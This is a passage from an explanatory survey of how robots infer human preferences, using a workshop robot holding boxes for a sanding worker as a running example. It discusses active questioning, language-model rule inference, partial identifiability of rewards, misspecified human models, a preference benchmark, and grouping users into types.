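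Information gain helps only if the robot is uncertain about the preferences it hasn't learned well. A robot that has learned from a careless demonstration may be confident about a speed the worker never thought about, and will waste questions correcting that error. Merker and colleagues use an earlier method to identify which features a demonstration taught poorly. They keep what the robot learned about the well-taught features, erase what it concluded about the neglected ones, and set the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. The robot's questions then focus on what the person neglected. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

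In simulations, the corrected starting belief improved results by 13% after five questions, compared with standard active learning. Merker and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people, who answered ten comparison questions per task about a robot carrying coffee. Both the corrected belief and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. Explanations also lowered the reported workload, although participants did not rank the versions with explanations significantly higher. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. In the simulations, when people attended only to the neglected feature, the robot could not learn from their answers how to trade it off against the rest. The study also gave the robot a correct list of neglected features and told participants which preferences to express, so it measured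 how well the robot recovered an assigned preference under favourable conditions and did not test how well it could discover a person's own.

The most informative questions can make a robot look as if it isn't learning. These are questions whose answers the robot can't predict, so it has to offer options that its current estimate scores about equally. Dennler and colleagues show that once this estimate is nearly right, the options score close to zero for the person too. After answering twenty questions, a worker may still see the arm do things they don't much like, even though the robot's estimate is now quite accurate.

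Their alternative, CMA-ES-IG, builds on a search method that draws candidate movements from around its current best guess and shifts that guess towards the ones the person ranks highly. The candidates improve but often look too similar to rank. CMA-ES-IG therefore draws many candidates, sorts them into clusters and shows the movement at the centre of each cluster. The person ranks these from best to worst. The robot treats a ranking of three as two choices, first the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two.

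Dennler and colleagues ran simulations in which 100 artificial users each ranked four movements 30 times. With four features, pure information gain learned the weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG, with an average agreement of 0.93 compared with 0.88, where 1 is perfect. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate, at 0.52 compared with 0.37. It was also faster, taking about 5 milliseconds to produce a question, while information gain took more than 6 seconds.

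The researchers then asked 14 people to teach a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small social robot to express happiness, sadness and anger through gestures. Participants rated how well the robot adapted to them on a scale from 0 to 8, giving CMA-ES-IG 5.18, the older search method 4.69 and pure information gain 4.48. They found CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than the older search method, but not significantly easier than information gain, and ranked it first overall. The researchers could not check the learned weights against participants' real preferences. The robots in this study used four and six features, and information gain had been the more accurate method in simulations with four or eight. People may therefore prefer a robot that seems to be improving, even if it learns their preferences slightly less well. I think designers should take that preference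 seriously, because someone who believes the robot isn't learning may stop teaching it.

Ranking movements still takes time away from the job. *CRED* (2026), another study of robot-chosen comparisons, asked its 25 participants only six questions per task and limited how many methods they tried so that they wouldn't get tired.

### When someone else operates the robot

A person may not be able to control a robot well enough to show it what they prefer. *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) splits the teaching between a resident, who knows which belongings are fragile and which belong together, and a remote expert, who knows what the robot's gripper can do. If the resident dislikes where the robot is about to put an object, they raise an open palm to stop it. The expert then steers the arm while the resident explains what they want. The robot records the object's final position relative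 to the other objects and uses it when packing alone.

The robot therefore learns from the expert's interpretation of what the resident wants. If the object ends up slightly to the left, the resident may have wanted it there, the expert may have misunderstood, or the gripper may not have fitted anywhere else. Kotapati and colleagues compared learning through an expert with a voice agent that used fixed keywords, and no language model, to turn one spoken instruction into a position. Twelve participants tried both on three tasks: protecting a fragile object from a heavy one, packing objects tightly or loosely, and placing an object near another of the same category. After each correction, the researchers rearranged the other objects and the robot applied the stored preference on its own.

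The voice agent's corrections were as good as the expert's for compactness and grouping, but the study could not establish this for protection. Participants spoke less to the voice agent, and longer instructions were not associated with better packing. Eight of the 12 participants found the two equally easy to use. Five considered the expert more reliable, three the voice agent, and four saw no difference. The compactness result is weak evidence about personal preference, because the score depended on how small a triangle the three objects formed, even if the participant had asked for loose packing.

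With the voice agent, grouping quality fell significantly after the objects moved. The system needed a rule about categories, but it had stored "group it with Object 2" as a fixed direction and distance from Object 2, which did not fully preserve the reason for putting the two together.

### What language models add

Language models can guess such a rule from a few stated examples. Suppose the worker says that the coarse sanding discs and the rasp go on the left-hand tray, while the fine discs and the polishing cloth go in the drawer. Using associations learned in training, a language model might infer that rough abrasives go on the tray and fine ones in the drawer. The robot would then put a new coarse belt on the tray, although nobody had mentioned belts. With only the earlier method, designers would have had to include roughness as a feature beforehand.

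This approach began with TidyBot, a household robot that Wu, Antonova and colleagues described in 2023. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) reports that TidyBot used a language model to infer general sorting rules from written examples of a user's preferences, then tidied up according to those rules. Later systems have extended the idea. APRICOT uses a model that can interpret images to put a user's demonstrations into words, then asks questions to narrow down the preference. LLM-Personalize trains the robot's planner, a language model, to match where a user prefers objects to be placed. Another system describes chores in terms of concepts such as fragility and predicts how the user would want the robot to handle a new chore.

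The inferred rule is still a guess. The worker may keep the coarse discs and the rasp on the tray because the job starts with them, in which case a fine disc needed at the start belongs there too. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) warn in *EgoAsk* that robots can generalise wrongly even from examples the user has given. The model's associations may also reflect social biases, which a later section covers.

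PARAssist tries to learn which tasks a person wants help with, without asking them for examples. A model that interprets images and text rates the demands of each task, such as lifting, bending, reaching overhead and remembering. The system compares the tasks people do themselves with those they ask the robot to do, then fits a logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as the model of a noisy choice between two options. When a request is vague, the system generates possible tasks and multiplies each task's relevance to the situation by the estimated probability that this person would want help with it.

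Aliasghari and Nejat tested this with the request "help me with the laundry". They used three scenarios, in which the user had previously asked for help only with tasks that required reaching high, bending, or lifting heavy objects. The system ran ten times on each. At least one of its top two suggestions both fitted the pattern and helped start the washing machine in 9 of the reaching runs and all of the bending and lifting runs. When the researchers removed the preference score, neither suggestion fitted the pattern in 7 of the reaching runs and 6 of the lifting runs. Generating the suggestions took about a minute on average. With less computation it took 20 to 24 seconds, but successes fell to 8 for reaching and 7 for lifting, while bending stayed at 10.

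The people in these scenarios followed very consistent patterns, and members of the research group played all the roles in a further test at a reception desk. The system has not been tested with ordinary users, whose requests depend on their mood and on how slow the robot was last time. It also doesn't distinguish what a person prefers from what they are able to do, which would matter if the person wanted to keep exercising a recovering shoulder.

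EgoAsk instead asks the user questions, and tries to do so while the answers are easy to give. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. A language model generates questions about an object whose answers would let the robot help later, such as who owns a mug and what they drink from it. It removes questions the robot already has answers to, then scores each remaining one from 0 to 2 on both its relevance to what the user is doing and its usefulness. The system multiplies the two scores and asks the question with the highest result, or waits if every result is zero. This is far cruder than calculating information gain, but it works for questions nobody listed in advance.

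Hu and colleagues asked 18 people to tidy household objects in a mock home under three conditions. In the first, the participants decided what to teach the robot. In the second, the robot asked questions during the tidying, and in the third, it asked them afterwards. The table gives average ratings of burden on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

| | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
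|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall what one was doing | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

Questions from the robot made it easier to know what to teach, and asking them during the task reduced the need to think back. The differences in interruption and overall workload were not statistically significant. Eleven participants preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves. The experiment did not test whether the robot's later help improved.

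EgoAsk stores each answer as a statement, along with any conditions the user gave, and changes it when the user explicitly corrects it. If our worker says "I always want it low" on a day when their shoulder hurts, such a system would keep that as a fact, whereas the Bayesian robot would gradually revise its estimate as the worker chose higher positions. But a person can read and correct a written statement much more easily than a set of weights, provided the robot shows it to them. One participant complained that EgoAsk said only that it had remembered their answer, not what the answer was.

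## How much can a few demonstrations reveal?

A robot that has watched a worker sand three boxes may have too little data, and watching more boxes being sanded will then help. But several reward functions may also explain the worker's behaviour equally well, which researchers call *partial identifiability*. In that case, more boxes of the same kind won't help the robot work out which function is right.

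### Sitting and standing

Suppose the worker always sits on the same stool, which puts their elbows 90 centimetres from the floor. When they stand, their elbows are at 110. The robot considers three equally probable preferences: the worker likes the box at 90 centimetres, at elbow height, or at 120 centimetres. For each box, the robot offers 90 or 120, and the seated worker picks 90.

With β at 1 and the same scores as in the last section, each choice of 90 lowers the odds of "likes 120" relative to the other two hypotheses by a factor of e. Its probability falls from 33% to 2.4% after three boxes and to about 0.002% after ten. But "likes 90" and "likes elbow height" predict the same choice every time, so the odds between them stay even however many boxes there are. Each has a probability of 48.8% after three boxes and almost 50% after ten.

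Asking the seated worker "90 or 120?" wouldn't separate the two preferences either, because both lead to the same answer. The robot would learn more about which preference is right from one box sanded standing up than from a thousand sanded sitting down. If the worker stands and chooses 110 when the robot offers 90 or 110, the probability of "likes elbow height" rises from about 50% to 73%.

The ambiguity matters only if the worker leaves the stool. Until then, both preferences put the box at 90 centimetres, so the robot will choose the right height either way. If the stool breaks and the worker prefers elbow height, a robot that has settled on 90 will hold the box 20 centimetres too low. At one point per ten centimetres, it loses two points per face.

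The same thing happens whenever two features always change together, as when pushing the arm down also brings the box closer to the worker.

### Rewards that fit equally well

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include a useless one, zero reward everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Any behaviour is thus consistent with a worker who cares about nothing. Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit, such as favouring those under which the observed policy clearly beats the alternatives. These criteria are a sensible way to break ties, but they add no evidence about the worker.

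The model of noisy choice handles the zero reward better. An indifferent worker would pick 90 only half the time, so three low boxes in a row are about three times as likely from someone who likes them low. Other ambiguities remain. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted choices, because the number cancels out of the formula. β and the reward also appear in the formula only as a product, so a worker who cares a great deal about height but chooses carelessly behaves exactly like one who cares half as much and chooses twice as reliably. The robot can learn which height each of them likes, but not how much a wrong height would bother them, which it needs to know to decide whether a question is worth the interruption.

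Some rewards cancel out over time. Suppose the worker gains a point whenever the box rises by ten centimetres and loses one whenever it falls by ten. If the box starts and ends on the same rack, and later points count as much as earlier ones, these points add up to zero however the worker does the job. More generally, we can add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state, without changing the best policy. Watching someone who behaves optimally can't reveal whether their reward contains such a term.

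Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences between rewards can't be detected from several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons, even when the data is infinite. They also analysed how much these differences matter for what the robot will use the reward to do. If they don't affect the robot's job, the data is good enough even though the true reward remains unknown. Demonstrations from the stool are therefore enough for a robot that will only ever serve the worker sitting down, but not for one that must also serve them standing.

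*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the same problem in economics. Economists often infer preferences to predict behaviour in conditions with no close precedent. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation, so researchers estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict what would happen under a lower one. The robot faces a similar problem when the worker stands up, and in both cases assumptions have to substitute for the missing observations.

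### Narrowing the possibilities

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) reports that researchers have tried to reduce the ambiguity with demonstrations in other environments, demonstrations by other people and other kinds of feedback. Asking the worker to stand up is one way to change the environment. In theory, if a person always acted optimally, watching them in a wide enough range of environments would leave only harmless ambiguities, such as the scale of the reward. But real workers make mistakes, and few will sand boxes in twenty different arrangements to teach a robot. The robot should therefore ask for changes that would distinguish between the preferences it can't tell apart. Moving the lamp, for instance, would not help it learn whether the worker prefers 90 centimetres or elbow height.

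Because people make errors, requiring a reward to fit their behaviour perfectly is also too strict. Suppose the worker holds the box at 95 centimetres. That height is not optimal for someone who likes 90 or for someone who likes 120, so a yes-or-no test rejects both rewards. Lazzati and colleagues instead measure how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible under each reward. The shortfall here is 0.5 points per face for "likes 90" and 2.5 for "likes 120", so "likes 90" is the better explanation. The robot can use these shortfalls to rank the candidate rewards, but two rewards with the same shortfall remain tied.

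Several imperfect demonstrations together can reveal more than any one of them alone. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. They then keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within that limit.

We can apply this to two boxes from the same worker, with a limit of one point per face. If the worker holds the first box at 90 centimetres, their preferred height must be between 80 and 100. If they hold the second at 105, it must be between 95 and 115, so only heights from 95 to 100 fit both. With a limit of half a point, the ranges would be 85 to 95 and 100 to 110, and no height would fit both. Either the limit would be too strict or the worker's preference would have changed between boxes.

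Kim and colleagues prove that the set of possible rewards never grows as demonstrators are added. It must shrink if a new demonstrator does enough that nobody has done before and has a low enough limit on their errors. They tested the method in a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one, and measured how far the truly optimal route fell short under the recovered reward. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A standard method that fitted one reward to all the demonstrations together barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

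However, the method assumes that all the demonstrators share one true reward. That is reasonable for the goal of the task, since every worker at the bench wants a smooth box, and one may be good at edges while another is good at corners. But it is a bad assumption for preferences. If a colleague likes the box at 120 centimetres, adding their demonstrations will push the robot towards a height that suits neither worker, or leave it with no reward that fits. Designers may also not know how far each person falls short, so Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting the limits by trial and error. Some ambiguity remains even with many demonstrators. A reward that is the same everywhere always fits, so the method also needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Kim and colleagues choose the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse.

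### Acting when the reward is still unknown

If the robot can't get more information, it can choose an action that works tolerably under every reward that fits. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose minimising the worst-case loss:

minₓ maxᵣ L(r, x),

where x is what the robot decides to do, r ranges over the rewards that fit, and L is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. Suppose the worker has just stood up for the first time and may like the box at 90 centimetres or at 110. Choosing either height risks a loss of two points per face. At 100, the loss is one point whichever preference is right, so the robot should choose 100.

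Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the approach with a simulated person, Alice, who assigns different values to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much more she would like always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, the rewards that fit the feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward from those that fit could be wrong by up to 1.64.

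Halving the worst possible error is useful, but the range runs from negative to positive, so six pieces of feedback had not established which policy Alice would prefer. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the smallest worst-case loss may still be too large. The robot then needs more feedback, or its designers have to accept a weaker guarantee. Their calculation at least shows when the loss is too large, which a robot would miss if it picked one reward and treated it as the truth.

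The worst case can also be a poor guide. If the robot has good reason to think the worker likes elbow height, holding the box at 100 to protect against an unlikely alternative makes it slightly wrong for everyone. In a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe worst-case methods as potentially too conservative and methods that pick any fitting reward as too optimistic. They favour averaging over the rewards that fit, and show that the robot can do this by planning with a single average reward.

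But an average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that equal weights can make some policies more likely than others before anyone has demonstrated anything, and they propose weights that avoid this bias. Averaging also may not identify a single best height at the bench. If 90 and 110 are equally likely, every height between them has the same expected loss, as with 90 and 120 earlier.

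Often the robot only needs to behave well in the current task, which it can do without knowing the true reward. If the worker will always sit on the stool, holding the box at 90 centimetres is enough. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24% without needing a unique account of why each traveller chose each road. But that model had far more data than any worker will provide, and the data came from many people. Copying behaviour also stops working when the situation changes, because the robot has learned to hold the box at 90 centimetres but not whether that height had anything to do with the worker's elbows.

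### Preference or mistake?

These methods all assume some connection between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what the robot can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) explains an observed policy π if

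p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann rule out scarce data as the problem by supposing that the robot already knows π, what the person would do in every situation. Any reward function R still fits, because we can define a planner that ignores R and always produces π. For example, the worker might care only about the colour of the ceiling, but sand boxes at 90 centimetres because their planner ignores what they want.

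A more troubling alternative reverses the person's preferences. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The worker's behaviour fits both "likes the box low, and picks what they like" and "hates the box low, and reliably picks what they hate". Asking the worker to stand up doesn't help distinguish the two, because a contrary worker will also pick the height they hate when standing. Asking which height they prefer doesn't help either, because the answer is more behaviour, and a contrary worker who hates low boxes would answer "low".

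The formula for noisy choices has the same symmetry. It contains β times R, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. The robot's designers ruled out the contrary worker by assuming that β is positive, which is surely right but which no demonstration could have shown.

Without an assumption of this kind, the robot can't do much to limit its losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier proof that, for any policy the robot follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half the maximum possible. For example, a robot that holds the box midway between 90 and 120 centimetres still loses half as much as one that chooses the wrong height.

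### Why simplicity doesn't help

A contrary worker seems a needlessly complicated explanation, so we might expect a robot that prefers simple explanations to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A robot with a *simplicity prior* initially gives higher probability to explanations with shorter programs.

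Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only a short extra instruction to reverse two signs. The two explanations are therefore nearly equally complex, so the robot has little reason to prefer the sensible one.

Some useless explanations may even be simpler than the sensible one. Any pair that explains the worker must contain enough information to reproduce π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. But some pairs add almost nothing to π. For example, the reward could be one point for doing whatever π prescribes and zero for anything else, and the planner could always take the action with the most immediate points. This explanation is close to the simplest possible, but it defines whatever the worker does as what they wanted, so a robot that accepted it would treat every slip of the sander as intended.

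A sensible explanation must contain more information than π, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these judgments can't be inferred from behaviour. They cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, then sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. This part of their case is a conjecture, but the result about reversed signs does not depend on it.

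Complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation has the shortest program, but they would need to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann's results cover languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also find that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

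### Assumptions about what people want

People infer each other's preferences every day, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that do not come from observation alone. A robot also needs such assumptions, for example that workers usually pick what they like and that nobody wants a sore shoulder for its own sake.

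They illustrate one possible source of such assumptions with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated that she probably holds the better cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the better cards. The rewards are exact opposites, but the action is the same. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether the program estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, though we would still have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. For a human Alice, we would have to interpret the processes in her brain.

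A workshop robot can't do that, but its designers can write down ordinary assumptions about workers. These easily rule out the contrary worker, but they are less helpful when reasonable people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Suppose a worker presses so hard on the last face of each box that the sander leaves marks. The worker may be careless when tired, or may care more about finishing early than about a few marks. Someone has to decide how likely each explanation is before the robot can learn from the marks, and the worker's supervisor may not be the best person to decide.

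### When the model of the person is wrong

Designers can also choose the wrong assumptions. Suppose the worker keeps raising the box to 120 centimetres to see the grain, but would choose 90 if they considered how sore their shoulder will be in the evening. A robot that treats mistakes as random will count every high box as evidence for "likes high". After ten boxes, the probability it assigns to this wrong preference will have risen from 50% to 99.995%. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many boxes, but this one happens every time, so more data increases the robot's confidence without making it more accurate.

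*Human irrationality* (2021) measured this effect with simulated people whose biases the researchers knew. Inference was much worse when it assumed random mistakes than when it used the correct model of each person. This happened both in randomly generated decision problems and in simulated driving with short-sighted people, who gave too little weight to later consequences. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed random mistakes. This suggests that our robot would benefit from modeling workers' tendency to give too little weight to a sore shoulder that evening, even if it misjudged how strong that tendency was.

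*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) identifies assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Under these assumptions, halving the model's error halves the maximum error in the reward. The paper checks this theory with simulated and human data. The result gives designers a reason to improve an imperfect model, since each improvement should lower the limit on the reward's error. To calculate that limit for a particular robot, designers would still need to know how wrong their model is, which the result doesn't establish.

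### What happens when the robot is told the preference

A robot may fail to follow a person's preference even when told exactly what it is. LIBERO-PeRM, the benchmark of simulated robot arms introduced earlier, tests this by stating the preference in text alongside the task. It therefore measures how well policies follow stated preferences in simulation, but doesn't test whether they can infer what a real person wants.

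Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose robot policies without training them on preferences. The best, π₀.₅, completed 97.6% of tasks when there was no preference to satisfy. They then trained it on demonstrations that followed preferences. The table shows how it did on tasks with a preference, before and after this training. Each attempt gets a satisfaction score of 0, 25, 75 or 100%, and an attempt that fails the task gets 0.

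| | Tasks completed | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, motion preferences | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| Before training, skill preferences | 100% | 25.0% |
| Before training, user profiles | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| After training, all kinds, familiar layouts | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| After training, all kinds, new layouts | 37.5% | 28.4% |

Before training, the policy mostly did the task without accounting for how the person wanted it done. User profiles were harder because they changed which object the robot had to choose, so a policy that didn't use the profile usually failed the task. Training largely fixed both problems as long as the objects stayed roughly where they had been in the demonstrations.

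Much of the drop in satisfaction in new layouts came from the robot failing the task itself. Dividing satisfaction by the share of tasks completed gives successful attempts an average score of about 97% in familiar layouts and 76% in new ones. The robot's ability to complete the task therefore fell far more than its ability to follow the preference.

Varied layouts helped more than extra demonstrations. With about 2,250 demonstrations in total, policies trained on five layouts did better than those trained on two, despite seeing fewer demonstrations per layout. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks that showed no preference also helped. Li and colleagues suggest that these make it easier to separate the preference from the task and the layout. The seated worker poses a similar problem, because the robot can't tell what the height of the box depends on until something else changes. Performance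 was still much lower when both the task and the layout were new.

How the designers combined the training data also mattered. When they trained the policy on ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards, it completed only 52% of tasks with no preference. Training on both together raised this to 91%, but the resulting policy completed only 67% of tasks with motion preferences, compared with 90% for a policy trained on preferences alone. The mixed training also helped when the text only implied the preference, such as by saying that a mug was just out of the microwave and too hot to touch instead of telling the robot to use the handle. Satisfaction on such prompts was 70%, compared with 43% for training on preferences alone. This inference is useful, but the robot makes it from a sentence about the mug, not from anything it has learned about the person.

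Instructions that conflicted with the task often led to failure. The policy completed the task but ignored the preference in 33% of attempts, followed the preference but failed the task in 29%, and did neither in 37.5%. The benchmark does not test whether a robot would notice such a conflict or ask what to do.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a policy could combine preferences or separate them. After learning two preferences separately, it scored 25% on satisfying both together. They then trained it on one preference alone and on the same preference paired with a second, and asked it to follow only the second. It completed 37.5% of the tasks, but its satisfaction score was 0%. Comparing the two sets of demonstrations should show what the second preference adds, so the data was not obviously ambiguous. At the bench, a robot with this problem might watch a worker who wants the box low,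 and then low and tilted, and still be unable to tilt it for a colleague who wants it high.

Most of these policies also learned from far more data than one person could supply. A worker who sands three boxes provides only three demonstrations, while the benchmark averages more than 100 recorded movements per task. A planning program generated those movements from a few human examples.

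## How does sorting people into types help a robot adapt?

A robot working with a new person has to decide where to hold the first box before it has seen that person make any choices. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a paper on learning users' preferences from their choices, calls this a cold start. The robot has only its starting belief about the person, which designers can base on data from other people if they have any. For example, they can divide those people into *human types*, groups whose members the robot treats as sharing one preference or strategy. The robot then only has to work out which type a newcomer belongs to. With four equally likely types, that takes two bits of information, so two reliable answers to well-chosen questions could be enough.

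### How much a group reveals about a newcomer

Suppose each worker has a preferred height but doesn't hold every box exactly there. Snagged cords, awkward edges and inattention shift boxes up or down with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If we measure height in units of 10 centimetres, this noise has a variance (average squared deviation) of 1. The robot has records of 15 earlier workers of one type, with four boxes each, and must predict the preferred height of a newcomer of the same type.

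If the robot averages the newcomer's own first four boxes, its expected squared error is 1/4. If it uses the type's average instead, there are two sources of error. The newcomer may differ from the type, and we can call the variance of these differences τ². The average of 15 workers is also not exactly the type's true average, which adds (τ² + 1/4)/15. The type's average is therefore the better predictor when

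τ² + (τ² + 1/4)/15 < 1/4,

which is true if τ² is below about 0.22. In other words, preferred heights within the type must have a standard deviation of less than 4.7 centimetres.

After the newcomer has sanded 20 boxes, the error of their own average falls to 1/20, and the threshold for τ² falls to about 0.03, or a standard deviation of 1.8 centimetres. Few groups of workers are likely to be that similar. Types therefore help most at the beginning, and the robot should rely on them less as it learns about the person. Recruiting more workers beforehand barely changes this. Even with an unlimited number, the thresholds would rise only to 0.25 and 0.05, because the robot can't learn from other people's data how this newcomer differs from them.

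The calculation also overstates the benefit of using types, because it assumes the robot knows the newcomer's type. Suppose one type likes the box at 90 centimetres and another at 120. Choosing the wrong type then produces an error of 30 centimetres, which is three units, or nine when squared. A 3% chance of that mistake adds about 0.27 to the expected squared error, which is more than the error from averaging the newcomer's first four boxes.

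### Blending the type with the individual

The robot doesn't have to choose between the two averages. It can combine them, giving the newcomer's own average a weight of

Z = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

and the type's average the rest. Here *n* is the number of boxes the newcomer has sanded and σ² is the variance of the noise. Insurers use the same formula to weigh a customer's own claims against those of similar customers.

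If heights within the type have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, τ² is 0.25 and σ²/τ² is 4. After four boxes, the robot gives equal weight to the type's average and the newcomer's own. If the type averages 90 centimetres and the newcomer has averaged 100, it holds the next box at 95. If the newcomer still averages 100 after 20 boxes, it holds the box at about 98. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error of each method, assuming the type's average is known exactly.

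| Boxes the newcomer has sanded | Type's average | Newcomer's own average | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 cm | 10.0 cm | 4.5 cm |
| 4 | 5.0 cm | 5.0 cm | 3.5 cm |
| 20 | 5.0 cm | 2.2 cm | 2.0 cm |

To use the formula, the robot has to know how much people differ. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data*, estimated this from the data. Their algorithm decides when a phone should suggest exercise. It models each user's response as a population average plus a personal deviation, and regularly re-estimates the size of the deviations by finding the value that makes everyone's data most probable. The algorithm relies mostly on data from the whole population when users respond alike, and more on each user's own data when they don't.

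Tomkins and colleagues compared this blend with one policy for everyone and with a separate policy for each user, in simulated trials where 32 users each took part for ten weeks. The single policy did very well when all users were alike but worse as they became more varied. Separate policies could adapt to each user but learned slowly. Averaged over the simulated populations, the blend's losses relative to ideal decisions were 26% lower than those of the method that Tomkins and colleagues considered the state of the art. In a live pilot with ten users, the blend's decisions tended to differ more from those of a single policy as a user supplied more data, though the trend was weak.

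The blend in that study represented only the population and individuals, not types. In one simulation, the users belonged to two hidden groups. The best policy would send the longer exercise suggestion 75% of the time to one group and 25% to the other. The blend sent it 59% and 36% of the time, while the single policy barely distinguished the groups, at 49% and 46%. A robot may therefore not need types if people vary smoothly around one average. Types are more useful when preferences form separate clusters, because the overall average may then suit nobody.

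### Finding types in recorded work

In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) developed a way for a robot to find the types in demonstrations, so designers don't have to decide on them. Nobody labels the demonstrations by type. Each demonstration is a sequence in which human and robot actions alternate, with the person telling the robot what to do.

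The algorithm represents each type by a *transition matrix*, a table of the probabilities that one action will follow another. It starts with random matrices and assigns each sequence to the matrix that makes it most probable. It then recalculates each matrix by counting the transitions in the sequences assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose one matrix gives a probability of 0.8 that the robot lowers the box after the worker steps forward, and another gives 0.2. If a worker steps forward three times and has the robot lower the box each time, those transitions have a probability of 0.51 under the first matrix and 0.008 under the second. The algorithm assigns the worker to the first matrix unless the worker's other transitions outweigh this difference. Since each probability depends only on the previous action, two people who make the same transitions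 for different reasons end up in the same type.

The algorithm also needs the number of types as an input. More types always allow a closer fit, and with as many types as demonstrations, each person would have their own. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore measured how spread out the sequences were within their clusters, and stopped adding clusters when another one no longer reduced the spread by much. An earlier version of the method, described in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014), used a formula that deducts points for every additional probability to be estimated. With six possible actions and 15 demonstrations, each extra type adds 30 probabilities, so it improves the score only if it raises the logarithm of the data's probability by more than about 41.

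The next step is to learn a reward function for each type by inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm calculates the average amount of each feature in the type's demonstrations, then searches for a reward whose best policy produces similar amounts. As with a single person, other rewards may fit the same demonstrations equally well.

Learning each type's reward separately also ignores the goal that all the types share. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) describes a method that learns one reward for the shared task and another for each strategy, and keeps the strategy rewards close to the shared one, so demonstrations from every type help the robot learn the goal.

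Finally, the robot plans without knowing its partner's type. It can see the position of the box, so it only needs a belief about the type, which it updates by Bayes' rule as it watches the person work. It then chooses actions that maximise expected reward over all the types it still considers possible, taking into account what it may learn later. Researchers call this kind of problem a *mixed-observability Markov decision process* because the robot can observe only part of the state. Keeping the observed and hidden parts separate makes planning much faster.

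A robot that plans this way may wait for the same reason it may ask a question. Suppose it considers 90 and 120 centimetres equally likely, and watching the worker for another moment loses 0.2 points but raises its confidence in one of them to 95%. With the scores used earlier, waiting cuts the total expected loss on the first face from 1.5 points to 0.35. In a 2014 demonstration by Nikolaidis and colleagues, a worker walked towards the robot's right and then turned left. The robot kept the box still until it was confident enough, then moved it to the left.

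### Testing learned types on a box

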